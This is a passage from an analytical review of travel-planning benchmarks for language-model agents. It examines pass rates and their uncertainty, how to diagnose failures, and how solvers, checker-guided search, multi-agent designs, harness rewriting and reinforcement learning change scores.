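| GPT-4-Turbo on TravelPlanner, data supplied | 1,000 | 4.4% | ±1.3 |

GPT-5.2 passed 49 of *WorldTravel*'s 150 tasks, so its pass rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 40%. That range assumes the tasks are independent, but many share a core scenario, so the real range is probably wider. DeepPlanning averages four runs of each task, in two languages, which reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but it still has only 120 different trips.

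The confidence-interval formula is unreliable when the pass rate is near zero. Amazon's Nova-Pro passed none of TREK's 533 solvable tasks, and Qi and colleagues give its 95% interval as 0.0% to 0.0%. But a model that passes one such task in 180 on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing none of the 533, so a fairer upper limit is about 0.6%. GPT-4-Turbo's earlier, often-quoted score of 0.6% on TravelPlanner's validation set came from a single passing plan out of 180.

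On *WorldTravel*, GPT-5.2 passed 49 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 32. If they had taken separate sets of tasks, the gap would be 11.3 points with a margin of about 10. They took the same tasks, so the comparison should rest on the tasks that only one of them passed. If GPT-5.2 passed all 32 tasks that Claude passed and 17 more, the evidence for a real difference is very strong. The evidence would be much weaker if GPT-5.2 alone passed 37 and Claude alone passed 20. Both cases give the same totals, so task-by-task results are needed to tell them apart.

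## Reading failures: planning, memory or tool use

A pass rate doesn't show why a plan failed. An agent may choose a hotel that breaks the budget because of a failure in tool use, memory or planning, and the finished itinerary may look much the same in all three cases. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change the test or examine the steps the agent took.

### Taking away the search

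In 2024, Xie and colleagues ran TravelPlanner both in full and with the data and destination cities supplied. In the full mode, GPT-4-Turbo passed every check on 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and the other four models passed none. This is the best-known early result in the field. With the data and cities supplied, GPT-4-Turbo passed 4.4%, Gemini Pro 2.1%, Mixtral 0.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.6%. These models are long out of date, but the comparison still illustrates the method's uses and limits.

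Searching mattered more than the small rise from 0.6% to 4.4% suggests, because a plan passes only if both the searching and the planning succeed. If the two succeed independently, GPT-4-Turbo's searching was good enough on about 0.6 ÷ 4.4, or 14%, of requests. An agent with perfect planning and GPT-4-Turbo's searching would then have passed about 14% of requests, while one with perfect searching and GPT-4-Turbo's planning would have passed 4.4%. This suggests that both abilities were poor and that planning was worse. The estimate is rough, because the 0.6% comes from only six passing plans and "searching" here includes choosing the cities.

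The individual checks are more informative. These are GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates on the easy requests, which involve one traveller and a budget:

| Check | Agent searches | Data supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Every item exists in the sandbox | 37.4% | 76.4% |
| Nothing necessary is missing | 53.4% | 94.5% |
| The order of cities makes sense | 44.5% | 99.4% |
| Within budget | 10.1% | 37.4% |
| Means of transport don't conflict | 70.1% | 60.1% |
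| Minimum stay at each lodging | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| All checks | 1.1% | 8.0% |

Missing items and odd routes almost disappeared once the agent had the data, so most of them came from errors in gathering information or choosing cities. More than 60% of plans still failed on budget, which suggests errors in planning or arithmetic.

Scores on two checks fell when the agent had more data. More data shouldn't make it harder to respect a minimum stay, so that drop may come from how the check works. An agent that has found little often leaves out its lodging or invents one, and the checker may then have no minimum stay to enforce. If so, the 46.8% overstates how well the searching agent respects minimum stays.

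Nearly a quarter of the plans still contained items that weren't in the sandbox, even though the correct ones were in the prompt, so searching can't have caused these errors. Xie and colleagues describe one case in which the agent gave the return flight the same number as the outbound flight. They attribute such errors to confusion between pieces of information in a long prompt, which makes them memory failures in the limited sense used here.

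In the full mode, models also made several kinds of tool-use errors. Every model except GPT-4-Turbo sent some searches with faulty arguments. Invalid actions made up 37.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's tool errors, and repetitive loops made up 6.0%. In some runs, it used the wrong year in every flight search and repeated the search after getting no results, until the test stopped it.

Such breakdowns can't explain most of GPT-4-Turbo's failures, because it delivered a plan on 93.1% of requests. They matter much more for Mistral-7B, which delivered a plan on only 7.0%, so readers can learn almost nothing about its planning from its score. Gemini Pro delivered a plan on 39.1%, partly because it tended to decline when it had gathered too little information. When it was given the data, it delivered a plan on 93.7%.

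One failure doesn't fit neatly under planning, memory or tool use. An agent wrote in its reasoning that it had to keep costs down, then picked items seemingly at random, including some expensive ones. It had the facts and the right goal, but its choices didn't follow from them.

### Supplying the timetable

*WorldTravel* applies the same idea to newer models and a tighter timetable. Its makers took the 30 tasks with five fixed entry times each and put the bookable times, opening hours, minimum visit lengths, journey times and arrival buffers into the prompt. They also told the agents to ignore prices and hotel preferences. Each count below is out of 30:

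| Model | Feasible plans, agent searches | Feasible plans, timetable supplied | Hard constraints broken, agent searches | Hard constraints broken, timetable supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 11 | 18.16% | 20.64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 5 | 32.28% | 29.40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 38.62% | 34.32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 6 | 38.94% | 33.74% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 4 | 1 | 37.16% | 33.13% |

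Supplying the timetable didn't lead to more feasible plans. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 36.67% of the tasks with or without it, and the total across all five models went from 27 to 26. Four of the five broke slightly fewer constraints when they had the timetable.

The result is plausible given how little searching these tasks need. The Berlin family's day, with three sights and two restaurants, takes about 14 calls: three lists (sights, restaurants and hotels), five guides, five booking pages and one table of journeys. The prompt allows 30. In the ordinary text setting, the tools also return clean descriptions, so there is little to misread. (The screenshots, which do cost models many feasible plans, aren't part of this experiment.)

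Thirty tasks are too few to show much about any one model, though. If we treat GPT-5.2's two runs as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 24 points, so a true gain of 15 or 20 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The five models together showed almost no change, which is better evidence and makes a large general gain unlikely.

The supplied prompt also requires every visit to end by closing time, without the ordinary prompt's exception for late entry times. If any of the 30 tasks depends on that exception, an agent that obeyed the supplied prompt would find no valid plan, which might hide a gain.

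Even taken at face value, the experiment rules out searching as the main cause but doesn't prove that planning is. The agents still had to infer from the request whether each visit should be brief or thorough. *WorldTravel* illustrates one failure in which the user asked for an in-depth tour, which takes four to five hours, and the model allowed two. In another, the model scheduled a tour for the morning, although it ran only at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. The model could have misread the request in the first case and failed to use a fact it had in the second. Either could also be a planning failure, in which the model couldn't fit every visit into the schedule and gave up on one to save the others.

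A companion experiment removed the prices and hotel preferences from all 150 tasks but still required the models to search. GPT-5.2 went from 49 feasible plans to 50, GPT-5.1 from 25 to 30, Gemini 3 Pro from 22 to 26 and Doubao from 13 to 27. The paper concludes that these extra demands have limited impact on feasibility, which fits GPT-5.2's results much better than Doubao's. For a weaker model, part of what looks like poor scheduling may be difficulty doing several things at once.

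### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records every search, result and decision, so it can show where a run first went wrong. Zhang and colleagues annotated 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, and sorted the errors into six categories. The last column here is an interpretation in terms of planning, memory and tool use, and isn't part of their scheme.

| Category | Example | What probably failed |
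|---|---|---|
| Insufficient search | The agent never looks up the journey between two sights | Tool use |
| Tool misuse | It sends coordinates with the wrong precision | Tool use |
| Misreported fact | It finds a price of ¥100 and writes ¥150 | Memory |
| Explicit constraint missed | It ignores a request for a three-star hotel | Memory or planning |
| Implicit constraint missed | It books four people on a flight with two seats left | Memory or planning |
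| Global inconsistency | Two activities overlap, or one day doesn't follow from the last | Planning, sometimes memory |

In 80 runs, the annotators counted 101 global inconsistencies, the most common kind of error, and 86 missed implicit constraints. One run can contain several errors of the same kind, so these counts can't be read as percentages of runs.

Only the misreported fact is clearly a memory failure, because the agent had the right price and lost it between the search result and the itinerary. Failures in several other categories can also come from memory. An agent that books four seats when two are left may have lost the number, or may have kept it but failed to treat it as a limit. The global category includes repeating the same type of restaurant over several days. The agent may have lost track of day one by day four, lacked the rule against repetition, or repeated the type because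 it predicted that the travellers would like it.

To tell a memory failure from a planning failure, researchers could restart a failed run just before the agent writes its plan and repeat the fact it neglected, for example that the flight has two seats left. If the error disappears, the agent had probably lost the fact, but if it still books four seats, the error is in its reasoning.

The counts also depend on how many chances a trip offers for each kind of error. A seven-day itinerary has dozens of places where two activities can clash but only one hotel preference to miss. Zhang and colleagues counted 52 global errors and 21 missed implicit constraints in the 60 failed shopping runs they annotated, or about 0.9 and 0.4 per run, compared with 1.3 and 1.1 for travel. Travel may be harder to coordinate, or an itinerary may just have more parts than a shopping basket.

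The transcripts also all come from one model. At its measured pass rate, Claude would have failed about 740 of its 960 travel runs, so the sample covers roughly a ninth of its failures. The sample shows fairly well how that model failed in late 2025, but it is weak evidence of how agents fail in general. A model that searched less would presumably make more errors in the first category.

### Comparing agents check by check

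Transcripts take a long time to read. A cheaper method is to compare how often different agents fail each check, and look for an agent that does well on most checks and badly on one. Qi and colleagues publish such figures for 15 agents on TREK. The table gives the share of applicable tasks on which five of them fell short:

| Agent | Invented item | Requested element missing | Over budget | Visit outside opening hours or too short | Too little travel time |
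|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 5.1% | 12.8% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 7.1% | 19.3% | 8.3% | 16.9% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.4% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.8% | 52.5% | 25.9% | 50.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.0% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 64.0% | 93.8% |

Agents differ most on the travel-time check, where failure rates range from 13.3% for GPT-5.6 to 93.8% for Qwen3-Next. Qi and colleagues call it the dividing line between planners and non-planners.

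DeepSeek's results are more useful than Qwen3-Next's for telling planning, memory and tool-use failures apart, because Qwen3-Next did badly on everything. DeepSeek was within five points of GPT-5.6 on the first four checks, so it evidently found real items, copied them correctly and kept to the budget. But it failed the travel-time check on 85.4% of tasks. A general weakness in tool use or memory would have shown up in the other checks too.

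The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the gap between the models because one short interval fails the whole check, but they would still differ without it. If a trip has ten intervals between activities and errors are independent, DeepSeek's rate would mean that it gets about 17% of intervals wrong, compared with about 1.4% for GPT-5.6.

It's less clear that the missing ability is planning. An agent that allowed 20 minutes between neighbouring museums, based on ordinary experience, would repeatedly fall short of TREK's 45-minute minimum. To fix this, it would need to look up the rule, which is tool use. Unreadable times also count as violations, and TREK's prompt includes a warning that "day1" is not a valid hotel check-in time, which suggests that some agents had written it. One repeated formatting error could fail nearly every plan an agent submits. A rate as high as 85% on a single check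 looks more like one repeated error than many unrelated ones, though confirming this would require examining the plans.

Qi and colleagues conclude that agents fail at scheduling, not at finding the travel-time rule. Agents could query the exact rule without penalty, and Qwen3-Next did so on 95.6% of tasks but still had the highest failure rate. However, a task counts towards the 95.6% if the agent made even one query, so the figure doesn't show that Qwen3-Next checked the journeys it got wrong. Grok 4.3 queried the rule on only 1.5% of tasks and failed on 76.2%, so not checking the rule is still a good explanation for its failures. Running both agents again with the rule in the prompt would help show whether they fail at scheduling or at finding the rule.

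TREK's lossless notebook rules out one kind of memory failure, in which a search result is never saved. The design still can't distinguish between an agent overlooking a price and an agent making a reasoning error.

### Effort and score

An agent may also fail because it did too little work rather than because it lacks an ability. The best evidence comes from DeepPlanning, where GPT-5.2 passed 35.0% of the travel tasks at its highest reasoning setting, making about 224 tool calls per task, but only 0.4% with reasoning switched off. From the second score alone, a reader would conclude that the model couldn't plan a trip.

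Zhang and colleagues tested nine models with reasoning and with little or none. With reasoning, the composite travel score rose for all nine, by between 4 points (Qwen-Plus) and 44 points (GPT-5.2). The full-plan pass rate rose from 6.7% to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.8% to 13.8% for Qwen3-Max, but stayed at zero for Seed 1.8 and Qwen-Plus.

These gains don't all have the same source. A model that reasons more may also search more, in which case better information could explain the improvement. But more searching can't explain Claude's gain. With reasoning on, its pass rate more than tripled even though it made fewer tool calls (72.9 per task instead of 79.5) in fewer turns (12.5 instead of 16.9). Either Claude chose its searches better or it made better use of what it found.

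One result in TREK points the other way. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, produced fully correct plans for 6.6% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17.1% for Kimi-K2.5. It left out requested elements on 42.6% of tasks, compared with 19.3%. Qi and colleagues suggest that long deliberation may make a model worse at following strict tool formats, but they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning because the two models are different versions. The reasoning model also used fewer tokens per task, about 68,000 against 92,000, so it isn't clear that it did more work. The nine comparisons within a model or model family should count for much more than this one.

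Token counts are a poor measure of deliberation. DeepSeek V3.2 used about 270,000 tokens per TREK task, nearly six times as many as GPT-5.6, and passed 4.9% of the tasks. Because the agent rereads the transcript at every turn, a high total may mostly reflect many turns. The lack of a link between tokens and scores across TREK's agents therefore doesn't show that thinking longer is useless. Testing that would require varying one model's effort while holding everything else fixed, which DeepPlanning's comparisons come close to doing.

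### From a failed trip to a general ability

If travel tests measure a general planning ability, models that plan trips well should also do well on other planning tasks. DeepPlanning allows a limited check because it also tested the same models on shopping tasks. Among the 16 models tested with reasoning, the rank correlation between full-plan pass rates in travel and shopping is about 0.6, where 1 would mean the two rankings are identical and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

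The link is moderate, and a shared planning ability is only one possible explanation. Stronger models tend to be better at almost everything, and the same people made both sets of tasks with a similar design. The shopping scores are also uncertain, because later corrections to that part of the test changed some models' results a lot.

Some models don't fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got 45.8% of the shopping baskets right, third among the 16 models, but only 0.7% of the travel plans. A general inability to plan can't easily explain that gap. Its travel plans met all the traveller's personal demands in 25.1% of tasks, well below the 42.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some specific habit may be the cause.

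The two Gemini models also rank differently on different travel tests, so a result from one test doesn't establish which model is better at planning travel. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the higher composite score on DeepPlanning's travel tasks, 52.2 against 41.8, but Gemini 3 Pro produced more feasible plans in *WorldTravel*'s text setting, 14.67% against 8.00%.

Results from outside travel make a broad diagnosis even harder. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that frontier models in 2025 rivalled the best conventional planners on large block puzzles. Models from the same year failed most of *WorldTravel*'s 30 tightest tasks, even though they were given the timetable and had only a handful of stops to put in order each day. The size of the search is therefore unlikely to be the problem. The models could be struggling to reason about clock times, remember every buffer, or decide how long a family wants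 to spend in a museum.

Rewriting those 30 tasks as bare scheduling problems would help to decide between these explanations. Each visit would become a numbered job with a fixed length and a list of permitted start times, with no mention of the family or the museum. If a model solved these problems but not the original tasks, that would show that it can schedule and that its failures start with understanding what the travellers want.

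## What raises scores: stronger models, solvers and training

Between January and March 2026, the best full-plan pass rate on the same DeepPlanning travel tasks rose from 35.0%, by GPT-5.2, to 61.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Other researchers have raised scores by as much or more without a new model, by giving an existing one a solver, a checker, a better harness or extra training. Some of these methods take planning work away from the language model, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the model itself plans better.

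### Stronger models

The table lists the best results for models working without such help. Only the two DeepPlanning rows are directly comparable.

| Test | Published | Best model | Full-plan pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, agent searches | 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.6% |
| DeepPlanning, travel | January 2026 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 35.0% |
| *WorldTravel*, text | 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 32.7% |
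| DeepPlanning, travel | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 61.5% |
| TREK, solvable tasks | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 46.2% |

The trend is clearer across successive models from the same company. On the March leaderboard from Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 61.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 18.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 35.0%. Some of Claude's gain may come from its maximum effort setting. But more reasoning doesn't always help. Qwen-3.5-Plus had a composite travel score of 76.2 with reasoning on and 81.6 with it off.

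OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 series and Google's Gemini 4 have since superseded all of these models, but the published tables for these tests include none of them. The 61.5% result is nine months old and probably understates what the best current models can do.

GPT-5.6's lead on TREK also needs some caution, because it partly reflects which models are missing. Qi and colleagues couldn't access the Claude models from their location, and they describe GPT-5.6 as the only frontier closed model in the comparison. The next-best agent, Kimi-K2.5, passed 17.1% of solvable tasks, and the median of the 15 agents was 6.6%.

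A single average can also hide large differences within a test. In *HyperMCTS*, Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an ordinary agent on DeepPlanning's trips. It averaged 13.4%, passing 25.0% of the English versions and 1.7% of the Chinese ones. They suggest that differences in the languages a model learned during pretraining may be partly responsible. Exact matching of Chinese place names, or trouble converting the plans into structured data, could also contribute.

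### Handing the planning to a solver

Hao and colleagues, in work presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, gave the planning to a solver, a conventional program that searches for values satisfying a set of formal constraints. The method has three steps:

1. The language model translates the traveller's request into formal constraints.
2. The solver finds a plan that satisfies them, or reports which constraints conflict.
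3. If there is a conflict, the model proposes a change to the request, and the solver tries again.

If the day with the tower, museum and gallery has a budget of €155, the constraints the model writes would include a gallery visit starting at 11:00 or 15:00, a tower visit ending by 13:00 and a total cost of at most €155. The solver would find no plan and could return a set of constraints that can't all hold, including the budget and the gallery's entry times. The model might then suggest spending one more euro or skipping the gallery. With €156, the solver would find one of the three workable mixes of taxi and bus.

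Hao and colleagues reported success rates as high as 97% on TravelPlanner with a solver. A correctly working solver never returns a plan that breaks the constraints it received, so the plan can't fail because the model made an arithmetic mistake.

The model can still ruin the plan by giving the solver the wrong constraints. Suppose it misreads the gallery's two entry times, 11:00 and 15:00, as opening hours. The solver could then put the gallery between the tower and the museum and use the bus for every leg. That plan costs €144, gets the travellers back at 17:30 and satisfies every constraint the solver was given. But they would reach the gallery at 12:30, when they couldn't get in, and the solver can't detect the error.

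Translating TravelPlanner's requests into formal constraints is fairly easy because they use only five kinds of hard constraint. People's own requests are more varied, and a similar method by Shao and colleagues succeeded on only 37.0% of the first 154 in ChinaTravel. Translation errors explain only part of the gap between this result and the 97% on TravelPlanner, since supplying the correct constraints raised the score by only about 8 points. A solver is guaranteed to find an answer only if it can finish its search in time, and ChinaTravel's schedules involve many more possibilities than TravelPlanner's daily plans.

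The kind of translation matters too. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a route-planning system, distinguishes two roles for the language model. As a parser, the model fills in a fixed structure for a separate program, which can handle only the kinds of constraint its makers foresaw. As a code generator, the model writes the logic as executable code. *CRAFT* places Hao and colleagues' method in this second group. Code can express constraints that nobody foresaw, but it also gives the model more ways to make a mistake.

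*ROAM* (2026) is a recent parser-based system. Its model turns a request into a record of preferred themes, must-see places, dislikes, daily start and end times, and assumptions about getting around. The system then retrieves candidate places, and an optimiser arranges them into days. By default, a day runs from 08:00 to 20:00 and the average visit lasts 60 minutes. The record's listed fields don't include the length of a particular visit, so a family that wanted four hours in the Berlin Story Bunker might be scheduled for only one.

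Even a perfect translation of a request can be too narrow, because people state limits they would be willing to relax. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 88 trips adapted from TravelPlanner, using a simulated traveller with hidden preferences. When Gemini 3.6 Flash planned from the request as written, the traveller accepted 12% of its plans. When the researchers added one trade-off, such as accepting a lower restaurant rating for much cheaper meals, acceptance rose to 55%. They kept only trips where such a trade-off mattered, so the gain would be smaller on ordinary requests.

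A solver-aided score measures the translation and the solver together. This is useful to someone choosing a travel assistant, who doesn't care which part did the planning, but it is weak evidence about whether the language model could have planned the trip itself.

### Searching with the checker's help

Another approach leaves the planning to the model but lets it try more than once. In LLM-Modulo, outside programs check each draft and report the errors, and the model revises the draft until it passes or the attempts run out. Mind Evolution keeps a population of drafts, and the model combines and revises the best-scoring ones.

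*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) uses a more cautious method called TRACE. When feedback suggests a constraint, the agent builds several plans that satisfy it. The agent adds the constraint to its list only if none of the feedback on those plans contradicts it. In a test on 50 TravelPlanner requests, the agent was given the data and a message about each check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced fully correct plans 90% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so 16% of the time.

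The two models identified all of the traveller's stated constraints about equally often, in 86% and 84% of cases. Most of Qwen's failures therefore came after it had identified all the constraints. The experiment has no run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash without feedback, so we can't tell how much of its 90% depended on the checker's messages.

Xiao and colleagues use tree search. The agent makes a few choices, completes the itinerary, gets a score for it, and uses the scores so far to decide which earlier choice to revisit. Their version also pools scores for the same combination of choices, such as a particular flight and hotel, whatever order the agent made them in. With up to five attempts per task, their method raised Qwen3.6-27B's pass rate on DeepPlanning's travel tasks from 10.4% to 33.8%. Tree search without pooling reached about 22%, so pooling accounts for roughly half of the gain.

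The scores that guide the search come from DeepPlanning's own checkers. The agent completes up to five itineraries, receives the official score for each and submits the best. This is a large advantage even if the agent plans no better than before. With a 10.4% chance of passing on each of five independent attempts, an agent would pass at least once on 42% of tasks (1 − 0.896⁵). The real gain would be smaller, because an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly.

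The shopping tasks better show what search can do without that judge. The same Qwen model scores its own baskets by comparing them with the request, without using the official answer. With search, the share of fully correct baskets still rose from 46.7% to 60.8%. Search therefore seems to help even when the feedback is imperfect, though this evidence comes from shopping tasks.

An agent that books real trips could check some things exactly, such as the total cost and the opening hours it has found, but it wouldn't have a list of every rule that will decide whether the plan succeeds. A fairer travel experiment would make the agent write its own checker from the request and use the official checker only for the final score.

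### Dividing the trip among agents

*HiMAP-Travel* splits each trip among several copies of one model. A coordinator gives each day a city, a role such as departure or full stay, and a suggested share of the budget. Separate planners then fill in the days, up to three at a time, without seeing one another's search results. A shared ledger records the money spent, the places used and the means of transport. The program that manages the ledger rejects any choice that would exceed the budget, repeat a restaurant or mix incompatible transport. If a planner can't find a workable plan for its day, it reports the problem and the coordinator revises the outline.

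In March 2026, the system passed 52.65% of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the system's makers had trained for the task. They cite earlier results of 42.68% for MTP, which used GPT-4 with hints, and 35.00% for ATLAS, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those systems used different models without this training, so the gaps don't show that one way of dividing the work is better.

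The paper's own ablations are more useful, because they remove one part at a time. These are the results on the 180 validation requests:

| Version of the system | Full-plan pass rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.78% |
| Without reports of unworkable days | 48.9% |
| Without parallel planning | 45.6% |
| Without the shared ledger | 43.2% |
| Without the coordinator | 39.8% |

The ledger is a kind of outside verifier, since it enforces some of the same rules as the final checker. It uses only the choices and prices that the agents give it, so a real travel assistant could use one.

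*HiMAP-Travel* argues that a single agent loses sight of the budget as search results pile up. On five-day trips, an agent planning the days in sequence kept to the budget on 98% of first days and 42% of fifth days, compared with 99% and 91% for the paper's system. However, an agent with perfect memory but poor foresight would show a similar decline, because money runs out as a trip goes on. Clearing old search results from the single agent's context, while changing nothing else, would help separate the two explanations.

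### Rewriting the harness

On DeepPlanning's travel tasks, rewriting a model's harness (the prompts, tools and procedures around it) raised scores more than tree search did. In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite the harness of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. At each step, GPT-5.4 saw failed runs, the checker's error categories and a summary of which earlier edits had helped. It then proposed one general change and two aimed at the most common errors, and the method kept the best of the three.

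After 4,000 trial plans, GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate on DeepPlanning's travel tasks rose from 25.0% to 64.4%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's score on the leaderboard. By the paper's estimates, that many trials would cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000 in calls to GPT-5.4-mini.

The researchers tuned the harness on 60 of the 120 tasks they scored, which could have inflated the result. But the harness also helped on the 60 unseen tasks, where the share of plans with any error fell from 73.3% to 34.6%, leaving about 65% fully correct.

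The tuned harness may still be fitted to this particular checker, because the unseen tasks follow the same rules as the others and GPT-5.4 had access to which rules the plans were breaking. Errors of timing and itinerary structure mostly disappeared, and route errors fell from 16.7% of tasks to 1.7%. Some of this improvement is better planning, but some may come only from learning to list every journey in the form DeepPlanning expects. Running the tuned harness on another travel test would show how much of the gain carries over.

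A better harness doesn't raise every model's full-plan pass rate. The same method raised Mistral-Medium-3.5's composite score from 32 to 42, but its full-plan pass rate stayed at 1.6%.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, explain what a harness can and can't fix, using two small Qwen models on DeepPlanning. They write the composite score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, as a product:

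composite score = share of tasks with a delivered plan × average score of the delivered plans

For the smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, a rewritten harness raised the score on unseen tasks from 0.16 to 0.30. Most of the improvement came from delivering a plan more often, on 90% of tasks instead of 55%, with fewer repeated searches. On unseen tasks where both versions delivered a plan, the average score rose by only 0.02. The useful edits added resources for the model, such as a record of its progress, a file of lessons or a new tool. Edits that blocked the agent until it followed a procedure mostly had little effect, unlike *HiMAP-Travel*'s ledger, which blocks specific bad choices and returns the reason.

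### Training with the checker as reward

Reinforcement learning uses the checker earlier, while the model's weights can still change. The model writes several plans for one request, the checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *HiMAP-Travel* uses a common version called GRPO, which compares each plan with the others in its group:

advantage of a plan = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

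Suppose one plan in a group of four passes and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful plan gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four plans earn 0, all their advantages are 0, so training doesn't favor any plan over the others.

That is a serious problem for a weak model, because with a pass rate of 2.2%, only about 8.5% of groups of four plans would contain a successful one. *HiMAP-Travel* therefore adds partial rewards, including credit for meeting preferences and a penalty that grows with overspending.

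DeepTravel uses reinforcement learning to train a single agent that plans the whole trip in sequence. *HiMAP-Travel* reran it with the same Qwen3-8B model, tools and 45 training requests as its own system. DeepTravel passed 43.98% of the test requests on average, 8.67 points less than *HiMAP-Travel*'s system. Its four runs ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%, and the best came close to *HiMAP-Travel*'s average. Dividing the work among agents seems to have made training more dependable as well as raising the average.

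*CARL* (2026) compares several ways of training two models of about the same size. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples. The last row is for the paper's own variant of reinforcement learning, which puts more emphasis on constraints.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | 45.0% | 5.6% |
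| *CARL* | 56.1% | 11.7% |

Reinforcement learning greatly raised Qwen's full-plan pass rate on TravelPlanner but helped the other model much less. One plausible reason is that a model that never passes at the start produces few good plans for training to reward.

An 8-billion-parameter model that passes 56.1% of requests has become good at this kind of task, but that doesn't make it a better general planner than the large models that pass almost none. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B agent on a different travel test, then ran it on TravelPlanner, where it passed 9.0% of requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.1. Some of what it learned evidently transferred, but the result is still far below the 45% to 56% that the same base model reached in *CARL*, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ in other ways.

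The gains from training don't come only from learning the output format. Tian and colleagues trained small add-on weights on the best of the models' own DeepPlanning runs, which raised the composite score on unseen tasks by about 0.13 for both sizes of Qwen. A control model trained on runs with shuffled answers did worse than the untrained one, so the content of the plans mattered. The control doesn't rule out that the models learned DeepPlanning's particular rules, which are also part of that content.

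### The dispute over outside verifiers

Some researchers hold that language models shouldn't plan alone. They argue that the model should propose plans and a conventional program should verify or construct them, because a plausible description of a plan is weak evidence that anyone could carry it out. Qi and colleagues trace this view to PlanBench and related work. Hao and colleagues' results support it, as does the drop of almost ten points when *HiMAP-Travel* runs without its ledger. Another reason to use a program is that it can check the cost and connections of an individual plan, whereas a traveller can't tell from a pass rate of 61.5% whether their plan is one of the good ones.

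Unaided scores keep rising, which counts against the strong claim that language models can't plan. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of DeepPlanning's travel tasks without a solver or access to the official checker. Plans for trips of several days had to pass 21 kinds of check, so luck can't explain the result. Frontier models have also matched conventional planning programs on large block puzzles. I think these results are enough to reject the strong claim, but they do little to refute the weaker one that the models aren't reliable enough to go unchecked.

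Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a model can verify its own plans. In 2024, models could barely tell good TravelPlanner plans from bad ones. Results for newer models are more mixed on *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of geographic agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.1% for judging whether a trip was feasible, but only about 19% to 21% on most measures of the route they produced. Kimi K3 did badly at both, scoring 16.0% and roughly 6%. Judging whether a trip is feasible is also a different task from verifying a plan, which requires finding the faults in a finished itinerary.

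It is also becoming harder to separate what is inside the model from what is outside it. GPT-5.4 could add a verifier to GPT-5.4-mini's harness as one of its edits. The verifier would be outside the model that plans the trip, but a language model would have written it. If models can write good verifiers from a traveller's request, the first group's practical advice still holds, even if their doubts about language models are wrong.

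So far, outside help hasn't mainly benefited weak models, because a model has to be able to act on feedback to gain from it. With the same kind of feedback, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 90% and Qwen3-4B 16%. Harness rewriting more than doubled GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate but did not raise Mistral's. The gain must shrink as unaided scores approach 100%, but the published results don't show where that begins. An inexpensive way to find out would be to run a current frontier model on the same trips with and without a simple program for costs and timetables.

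## Adding unstated needs, impossible requests and conversation

Travellers often leave out what matters to them, ask for impossible trips, or change the request halfway through. Most of the tests so far avoid these cases by giving the agent one complete request that has a solution. Tests that include them have to score good guesses, justified refusals or useful questions as well as plans.

### Needs that follow from who is travelling

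Most TREK requests name between one and three of 13 traveller types, such as "with pets" or "elderly travelers". Qi and colleagues wrote a table of the facilities that each type needs. These are four of its entries:

| Traveller type | Hotel | Attraction | Hire car |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pets | Pet-friendly rooms, rest areas, pet beds, durable flooring | Pet-friendly areas, water stations, rest zones | Pet seat belts, pet-friendly cars |
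| Elderly | Lifts, grab bars, medical contacts, dietary breakfasts | Wheelchair rental, benches or rest areas | Advanced driving assistance |
| Business | Fast Wi-Fi, business centre, meeting rooms, laundry, printing | Fast Wi-Fi | Onboard Wi-Fi |
| Photography | Scenic rooms, sunrise calls, photography packages | Photo spots, guided photo tours, charging stations | Remote shooting support |

A booking needs only one facility from the relevant list. But the checker tests every combination of traveller type, city and kind of booking, and the plan must pass every test. The checker runs eight tests on hotels and attractions alone for an elderly couple who enjoy photography and visit two cities.

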